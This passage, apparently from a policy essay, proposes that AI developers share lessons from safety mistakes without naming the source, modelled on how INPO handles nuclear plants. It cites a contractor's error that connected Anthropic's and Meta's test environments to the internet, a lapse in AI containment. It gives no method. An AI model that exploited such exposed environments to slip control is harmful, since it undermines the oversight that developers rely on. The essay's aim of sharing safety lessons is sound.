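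Developers could begin with work where they already agree on what counts as a mistake. An experienced engineer from another developer might have found in an afternoon the contractor's error that connected Anthropic's and Meta's test environments to the internet. INPO sends the lessons from such discoveries to every member without naming the plant, and developers could do the same without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.
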